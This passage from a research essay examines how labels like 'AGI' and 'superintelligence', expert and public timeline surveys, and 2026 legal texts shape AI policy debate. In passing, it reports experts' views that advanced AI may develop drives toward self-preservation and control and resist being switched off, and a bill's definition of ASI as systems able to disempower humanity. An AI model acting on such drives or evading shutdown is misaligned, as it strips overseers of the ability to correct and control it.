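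Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in a footnote to *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all of the processes used as examples in research on exponential growth bias can grow only so far, so a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. Some psychologists go further and suggest that people underestimate exponential growth partly because experience has taught them that growing things usually level off. On this account, the "bias" is a sensible rule that works badly in artificial examples and at the beginning of epidemics.

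The two sides dispute the shape of AI's true growth curve. People might give a low forecast because they fail to compound the growth, or because they compound it correctly but expect chips, data or money to run out. A researcher can distinguish the two by asking people to suppose that a model can complete one-hour tasks today. How long would its tasks be in two years if the length doubled every four months? And how long do you actually expect them to be?

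The answer to the conditional question is 64 hours. Someone who answers 64 but expects 20 understands exponential growth and doubts that it will continue, so explaining exponential growth bias to them would be pointless. If someone answers 10 to both questions, they have probably made an arithmetic error, and it would be interesting to see what they expect after correcting it.

Logarithmic charts, which METR's readers often see, make it easier to read off what continued exponential growth would bring. But because people are good at extending straight lines, these charts may also make continued growth look like the natural outcome. That could mislead readers, since an S-curve also looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart until it nears its ceiling. The fairest chart would show where an exponential and several S-curves lead from the same data.

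Correcting the bias also has different policy implications for AI. During the pandemic, people who realised that cases would multiply had an obvious measure to support, which health authorities were recommending. Faster AI growth has no such obvious remedy. Supporters of the dominance doctrine would take it as a reason to build faster, and supporters of the extinction doctrine as a reason to stop. The correction might therefore make both groups feel more urgency without bringing them closer to agreement.

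### What people call a system

In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested part of Sinha's argument, the claim that the name "artificial intelligence" misleads people. They described automated decision-making systems to members of the public and varied only the term for each system, using terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how people perceived a system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

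A change of name can therefore alter people's opinion of the same system. This makes it plausible that the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" have effects of their own, but the outcomes measured were perceptions and evaluations, and people may trust a system less without wanting a law about it. Langer and colleagues' terms are also roughly interchangeable names for the same software, while AGI and superintelligence are supposed to name different levels of capability. If people support stricter rules for "superintelligence" than for "AGI", they may be responding to that difference in capability rather than to the words themselves.

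A researcher would have to keep the description of a system constant to isolate the effect of a label such as AGI. For instance, everyone could read about a system that does any office job as well as an experienced employee and can run without supervision for a month. Some readers would see it called AGI, others superintelligence, and others only "the system". Any difference in support for regulation would come from the label, including whatever readers associate with it from films and the news.

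### Existential-risk messages and present harms

Of the four hypotheses about policy, experiments have most directly tested the claim that talk of advanced AI draws attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

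The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried respondents much more than existential risks did. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and reading about one risk leaves less for others.

Hanna and Bender's complaint could still hold where time or money is limited, however. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that devotes its spring hearings to superintelligence cannot use them to examine biased hiring software. Funders and journalists face similar limits. Testing this would require a measure that forces a trade-off, such as asking people to divide a fixed enforcement budget. Headlines about catastrophe also differ from the three-tier picture, which a speaker can use without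 mentioning extinction.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can ask how likely something is by a given year, or by which year it will reach a given likelihood. A perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but the dates or probabilities in the question may influence real people's answers. Anyone who surveys experts about AGI faces the same choice of wording.

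Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared the two forms in May 2024. Their respondents were 582 AI researchers, who had published at leading conferences, and 825 US adults in a nationally representative sample. The subject was not AGI. It was when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Each respondent answered one form of the question, with these median results:

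| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and compared the medians of these curves between the two forms. They found no significant difference (p = 0.882). This fits the idea that wording matters little, but it does not prove that there is no difference.

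The answers about the distant future look less consistent. Adults asked for a probability by 2100 said 60 percent, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 90 percent said 2075. Researchers asked the first question said 70 percent, and those asked the second said 2100. The gap is probably because people who had to name a year could not answer "never", as Dreksler and colleagues point out. In a separate question, the median adult gave a 25 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot truthfully name a year by which it is 90 percent likely, because their probability never exceeds 75 percent.

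The same problem would affect questions about AGI or superintelligence if many respondents doubt that either will ever arrive. It affects the 50 percent year less than the 90 percent year, because fewer people think the chance of "never" is above 50 percent than above 10 percent. A survey that offers "never" as an answer avoids the problem.

People with similar expectations about timing can want very different policies. Researchers' and adults' forecasts did not differ significantly (p = 0.383), yet 41 percent of adults and only 17 percent of researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Two-thirds of adults wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41 percent of researchers. But the groups differ in many ways, including how much of their income depends on AI research, so expecting earlier dates might still make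 people in either group more supportive of regulation.

Dreksler and colleagues asked people for a date rather than giving them one. To test whether short timelines change policy views, researchers have to give some people an early date and others a late one, then ask both groups about the same policy.

### Measuring preferences about AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that could be adapted to such questions. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair, and rated both. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the rules put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national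 or international.

In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can measure each one's effect by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as large.

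The results varied by country. In China, the preference for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Across the sample, respondents with high incomes, university-level education and professional jobs put somewhat less weight on safety than others. An experiment on the general public in one country may therefore be a poor guide to lawmakers' views or to the prospects for a treaty between the United States and China.

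People who saw AI as riskier and less predictable preferred safety more strongly. This is only an association, but labels and dates could still matter, since a word like "superintelligence" might change how risky AI seems. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary labels or dates. If they were added to the list of features, a participant who saw "AGI" in one proposal and "superintelligence" in the other would notice the contrast and might guess the purpose of the study. The comparison would also be unrealistic, because most people who hear a speech about superintelligence do not hear the same speech about AGI straight afterwards.

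### A design that could settle the matter

A better design would give each participant one short briefing about a future AI system and vary the label, arrival date and account of growth independently. The label could be "AGI", "superintelligence", "advanced AI" or none, with the system's abilities described the same way every time. The briefing could give 2028, 2040 or no date. Half the participants could work through a continued exponential in steps, as in Lammers and colleagues' third study, and half could read the same data without the steps.

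Each of the four hypotheses would then need its own outcome.

| Hypothesis | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stages lead people to postpone rules | Support for binding rules on today's AI this year | A label, especially with a late date, lowers support |
| A stage defines what to ban | Support for a ban on the described system and, separately, for limits on AI in general | "Superintelligence" raises support for the ban only |
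| Stages encourage a race | Support for public spending to build the system before other countries do | A label raises support, although the rival's lead is the same |
| Stages draw attention from present harms | Division of a fixed budget between fraud, bias and future systems | A label lowers the share for fraud and bias |

The experiment should ask a random half of the participants, before the policy questions, what they think the system can do and when it will arrive. Without this, a null result would be hard to interpret, because some people may have ignored the date in the briefing or not believed it. Asking only half would show whether these extra questions affect answers about policy.

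The experiment would have to be large. If support for a policy is near 50 percent, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d*, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d²

For a difference of 5 percentage points, *n* is about 1,570 people per group, so four label groups need about 6,300. The same people can also be used to compare dates. If the true difference is 3 points, closer to the weaker preferences that Lundgren and Tallberg found, each group needs about 4,400 people and the whole study about 17,400. Schonger and Sele could use about 115 students per group because they were looking for differences of 20 points. With 1,570 people per group, an observed difference of zero would rule out label effects larger than about 3.5 points in either direction.

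Testing whether a label's effect depends on the date requires even more participants, because researchers would be comparing differences between smaller groups. They could reasonably test the separate effects of label and date first, and test combinations only if both mattered.

Some Americans may hear "superintelligence" as a sign of support for President Trump, because of his attempt to rebrand AI, so researchers would need to record participants' political party and repeat the study in other countries. They should also include staff who advise legislators, because these people write the rules and may already have firm definitions.

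This design tests whether labels and dates change policy views, but people could also choose the growth view that suits the policies they already want. Lammers and colleagues' finding that conservatives perceived less growth in coronavirus cases is compatible with this. The researchers attribute the finding to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but people who disliked lockdowns also had a motive to believe that cases were rising slowly.

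A separate experiment could test whether people's policy preferences influence their forecasts. Everyone would read the same evidence about AI progress. One group would then learn that rapid progress would trigger a policy they had earlier said they opposed, such as a ban on large training runs, and another that it would trigger a policy they had said they supported. If the groups' forecasts then differed, the policy must have influenced them, because both groups had seen the same evidence. The experiment would be worth running on AI experts as well as the public, because experts' forecasts carry more weight and many experts have strong views about regulation.

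In both experiments, researchers should contact participants again some weeks later, after showing half of them the best opposing argument. In public debate, people hear about AGI repeatedly and from more than one side, and an effect that disappears after one rebuttal is unlikely to change a law.

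## What surveys show about expected dates and policy wishes

Lawmakers who want to know when AGI will arrive usually turn to surveys of experts. Surveys record what people expect, what they want governments to do, and which answers tend to be correlated. They cannot show that the forecasts are right, or that expecting AGI soon causes people to want stricter rules.

### Two questions about nearly the same event

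AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year.

One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about the "full automation of labor", which occurs when machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what is feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

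Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but the researchers expected it decades later. The table gives the years by which they thought each had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

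| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the first survey, in 2016, the HLMI date was 2061, so it has moved 19 years closer. The gap between the dates for the two questions in 2024 is almost three times as large, so the choice of question changes the expected date more than eight years of AI progress did.

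Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about jobs like surgery may have made full automation seem further away. (The most common type of answer for the last occupation was computer and mathematical work, where AI has since made some of its fastest measured progress.) Some respondents may also not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupations", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

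The definition can also change when others quote the result. Sarma and colleagues cite the 2047 date in their RAND report, but describe HLMI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a far lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader of the RAND report could conclude that researchers expected a fairly modest AGI to take until 2047.

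### How many answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half named the years by which HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and their answers put the 50 percent date 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers put the 50 percent date 34 years away. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two forms when they asked about subjective experience in AI, but the form did make a difference for HLMI.

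Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 20 and 5 percent. The average is 50 percent, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although three of the five think HLMI will probably come later. The median is only 40 percent, so using it instead would give a later headline date.

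The estimated dates also depend on the type of curve fitted to the answers. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which always reach 100 percent eventually, so they cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come. The date for full automation depends especially on the fitted curves. The 2023 estimate was 93 years away, but half the respondents usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead.

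In 2023, the surveyed researchers thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI proposed a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years later. If the proof holds up, it came about 24 years earlier than the researchers forecast.

A Forecasting Research Institute panel made a similar mistake about programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score on a hard coding benchmark of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. These examples give some reason to suspect that experts' AGI dates are too late. But AI has improved unusually fast at mathematics and programming, so the AGI dates are not necessarily too late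 by the same number of years.

### Other forecasters, other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, considered a version of AGI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Besides superforecasters, the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists.

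Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit this condition. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. If half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. This figure is approximate because the medians of two questions do not combine exactly.

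Asking experts to predict what their panel will say avoids the need for an outside judge, but the results can mislead readers. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the Institute first reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23 percent if she expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

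Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, defines general AI by specific tests. A "weakly general" AI has to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well at school-leaving mathematics and learn an old Atari game. In July 2026 the forecast for such a system was August 2028. A second question requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, answer questions well in many academic subjects, program well and assemble a complicated model car. The forecast for that system was October 2032 in the same month. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that it had been 2031 in April 2025, so the date moved later during a period of fast progress on benchmarks.

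Researchers in the newest poll expected AGI earlier than any other group of researchers did. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent expected it in three to five.

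| Forecasters | What has to exist | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
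| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes four easier tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes four harder tests, one of them physical | 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

Different definitions explain much of this spread, but not all. The Institute's definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, which should make it easier to meet than HLMI, yet its experts gave a later date. The harder Metaculus question requires robotic skills, yet its forecast date is still much earlier than the Institute's. A system might pass the four tests in that question long before it mastered every occupation, but the forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, while the Institute recruits a panel.

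The Cybernews sample is small enough that chance alone could move the 22 percent by about eight points in either direction, and researchers who feel strongly about AGI may have been more likely to reply. More than half also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since about 66 percent thought AGI existed already or would within five years, at least 18 percent must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, but any who thought AGI already existed contradicted themselves.

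Cybernews asked separately about ASI, which it described as far better than the best human experts in many intellectual fields. Six percent of respondents thought it already existed. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 70 percent thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. Given these definitions, most researchers treated AGI and ASI as different technical problems rather than one problem with a short wait between the two.

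### How fast the step after human level would be

Sexton's memo told lawmakers that AGI would quickly lead to ASI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about a similar step, from HLMI to AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave this a 10 percent chance of happening within two years and a 60 percent chance within 30 years. HLMI is already better than people at every task, so the step from a weaker kind of AGI should take longer.

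Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and speeds up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly right, even though the expected date for HLMI moved 14 years closer. An early date is therefore weak evidence that someone holds the exponential view.

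Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, because they use models that outsiders have not seen, or they may have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress.

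As Portfolio notes, the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents staff at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. If those staff expect faster progress, a more complete sample would give earlier expected dates.

### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, to look for the beliefs behind these differences. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when people should build it: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

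The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Other experts saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they gave more priority to safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI got an average of 3.4 from experts who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 from those who never wanted it.

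These correlations concern the date people *want*, not the date they expect. The only item that touched on expected timing was the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42 percent accepted. That statement combines a forecast with a judgement, since someone could expect AGI in 2060 and still think it worth worrying about now.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of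 the sample worked on AI safety, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. A small group that knows the terms and worries about the risks can produce such a correlation by itself.

Field also tested whether reading changed participants' views by randomly assigning each of them one of four texts. Three were short texts by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher worried about alignment; Bill Joy, who warned about several technologies; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The slight rise in concern was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects.

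The arguments may have had a modest effect that the survey was too small to detect. Only 87 people reached the last part, or about 22 per text. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one point on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after reading helps, but may not have been enough. One participant criticized the text for extrapolating "naively from a graph", and noted that Moore's law, extended far enough, would require impossibly small transistors. This is the argument for an S-curve, and teaching the participant more safety terms would not have answered it.

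### What the public expects and wants

Portfolio reports that members of the public predicted slower AI progress than experts did on 71 percent of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions.

Fors Connolly and colleagues, sociologists at Umeå University, surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. Of these, 28 percent expected AI to lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, while 34 percent expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

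In the three-tier picture, superintelligence comes after human-level AI, so the share of respondents expecting human-level AI should be the higher one. At least 5 percent must expect superintelligence without human-level AI. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a machine could outthink people and still be unable to do physical tasks such as cutting hair. But it suggests that the public does not think of AI as a series of stages, even when politicians and companies describe it that way.

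In the Swedish survey, 72 percent of respondents said AGI would not happen, and only 5 percent chose "more than 20 years". Among those who did expect it, the median answer was 11 to 15 years. These results contradict the survey's summary, which says that people projected AGI more than 20 years ahead. The 72 percent are probably less certain than they seem, because respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", and someone who thought human-level AI was 40 percent likely would reasonably have chosen "will not". The wording resembles the AI Impacts question about occupations, and a question about tasks might have led more people to say AGI will happen.

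The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to study attitudes to digital minds, covered policy, unlike the Swedish survey. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers that 1,099 US adults gave between May and July 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, average support for "banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" was 4.66. Support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems averaged 4.64.

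The public leaned towards a ban, but only moderately. Some of that support may come from people's tendency to agree with survey statements. Respondents' agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90, but their disagreement with the opposite statement implies support of only 4.60. The questions about bans had no opposite version, so the same check isn't possible for them.

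The question about a ban also mixes AGI with ASI. It uses "AGI" to mean AI that is smarter than humans, which many people would call superintelligence, and doesn't specify how much smarter. A campaigner could cite the result as support for banning either one.

Miotti hopes to ban superintelligence while other AI development continues. In the AIMS data, however, people who supported bans on advanced AI were also much more likely to support slowing AI down in general (a correlation of 0.64). People who would support his ban may therefore care less than he does about the distinction between superintelligence and other AI.

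Support for a ban did not depend on expecting extinction. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86). They were more inclined to agree that AI may harm people in the United States (4.94) and future generations (5.07). Bullock and colleagues combined these answers into a measure of perceived risk, which predicted support for bans better than trust in government, companies or AI did. Their analysis did not include expected dates.

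### Whether early dates change policy wishes

The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough comparison of expected dates and policy wishes over time. Both surveys in the table included a question about what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future.

| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Date by which HLMI is 50 percent likely | 2047 | 2042 |
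| Median chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |

The expected date of HLMI moved five years closer and the median risk estimate doubled, yet the share who preferred slower progress hardly changed. Opinions within that group did become stronger, as the share who wanted *much* slower progress rose from 5 to 9 percent. If expecting HLMI sooner made researchers much more cautious, the overall shift towards slower progress should have been larger.

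However, the two surveys did not follow the same group of people, and opposite reactions could cancel out if an earlier expected date made some researchers want a pause and others want a race.

In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40 percent of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 16 percent wanted to pause it, according to Alliancy. These shares are much higher than those in the AI Impacts surveys. Researchers may have become more cautious during a year of pauses and security incidents, but Cybernews also polled a much smaller sample and asked a different question. AI Impacts asked about global progress and told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

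Even a clear correlation between expecting AGI early and wanting strict policies could have several explanations, and Field's two clusters would look much the same under each. People who expect AGI soon may want rules because time is short. People who dislike AI companies may want rules anyway and pay more attention to alarming forecasts. Or trust in institutions may influence both answers.

Because the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel every month, it could regularly ask about policy as well as dates, and check whether panellists who came to expect AGI sooner then changed what they wanted governments to do. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because a dramatic news event could change both answers at once. None of the surveys described here was designed to sample legislators or their staff, so they don't show what lawmakers expect.

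## What laws and contracts show about AGI and superintelligence as defined terms

Some lawmakers have written definitions of AGI or superintelligence, though no survey has shown what lawmakers mean by these terms. A legal text can show which systems its terms cover and what happens to the people who build those systems, but not why the drafters chose the terms or what they would have done without them.

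### The order that renamed AI

Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, but earlier regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order's full text, which Hindustan Times printed, uses the new name in two senses.

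The opening section treats "Super Intelligence" as a stage beyond AI. It says that the newest systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field got its name, and that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But the third section defines the term as everything US law already calls artificial intelligence, which means machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition includes a spam filter that has learned to predict which messages are junk.

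The order has few legal effects because it changes the label but keeps the definition. The law firm analysis *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that the order amends no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties.

The order gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the abilities described in the opening section. In the draft, the adviser must assess whether this definition should expand or replace the existing definition of AI. If Congress narrowed the legal definition of AI to the most advanced systems, laws that rely on it would stop covering simpler software. For example, if a statute requires agencies to list all the AI they use, a program that sorts benefit claims would be on the list today, but it might drop off under a definition written for systems that "unlock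 new forms of creativity".

The 60 days ended on 28 November, as IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate* notes. No proposal seems to have become public by early December. The science adviser may still have delivered one on time, because the order requires only that the President receive it. In any case, only Congress can change the statutory definition.

### A name chosen for its effect

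Trump explained the new name to the UN General Assembly a week before he signed the order. He said the word "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A White House spokesperson quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) said the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

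Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving AI's reputation. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Langer and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that a new name could change how people judge the same software. But nobody has shown that this name would make people like AI more, and it could just as easily remind them of the systems campaigners want to ban.

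Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian article based on reporting by The Atlantic, says that Trump held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, to choose a name. "Superior Intelligence" won, but he picked "Super Intelligence", which had not been an option. The name did not come from a technical judgement that AI had reached a new level, although Croxton points out that "super intelligence" was already a term of art.

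The wording of official documents has changed faster than speech. A month after the order, the US immigration enforcement agency was seeking bids for "SI-powered" surveillance technology, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi news report *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*. Researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories still said "AI" in meetings and then corrected themselves.

A document may have the new name in its title but not use it to decide who has duties. On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. According to Arnold & Porter, the accord says these measures should apply to every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", the most advanced ones. The accord therefore doesn't cover a company that makes only spam filters,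 even though spam filters count as "Super Intelligence".

### Will companies have to say "Super Intelligence"?

Trump's statements have gone much further than his order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he promised to ban the term soon in "all relevant documents, and everything else". On 28 November he complained that the Fox News host Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", and wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* notes that Trump did not explain who would have to use the term or how.

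The SEC regulates stock markets and what listed companies tell investors, and has little power over what television hosts say. When IBTimes UK checked Trump's claim, the SEC had not announced any such rule. On 3 December it published a statement by its chief accountant on the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*, 2026). The statement doesn't show that a mandate had begun, because the SEC had already used the term on 9 November to describe a roundtable on data (Newsroom America, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). Both uses are the agency's own wording, which is what the order covers.

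The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists several ways the SEC could put pressure on companies. It could define "super intelligence" and say that a similar term might mislead investors. It could also issue guidance, or have its staff ask companies why their filings still say "AI". A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of what the change would cost companies, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Key4biz adds that an appeals court limited the SEC's power to impose specific wording in 2015. William Birdthistle, a former director of the SEC's investment management division, sees no credible legal way to make the term mandatory.

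Trump defends the term "super intelligence" as more accurate, but it could be less accurate in a company's filings. An investor who reads that a bank uses "super intelligence" to screen loan applications may imagine something far more capable than the bank's actual statistical model.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI). They introduced it on 23 September as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would permanently ban the development and deployment of ASI, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate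 death penalty".

These penalties make the definition of ASI important, and the sponsors have described it in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, sets a lower bar for ASI than their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Early summary | Release of 23 September |
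|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
| Range | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems not yet at that level | Count if someone could easily modify them to reach it | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

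The early description would cover much of what people call AGI, because a system that only matched people at a wide range of mental work would meet it. To meet the later description, a system would have to be better than people in more than half of all domains.

The phrase about modification could matter just as much. Suppose a chatbot knows less than an educated adult until someone spends five minutes connecting it to a search engine. Under the early description, the chatbot could count as superhuman in general knowledge even before anyone connected it. The developer would have to consider what other people might add to a model as well as what the model can do.

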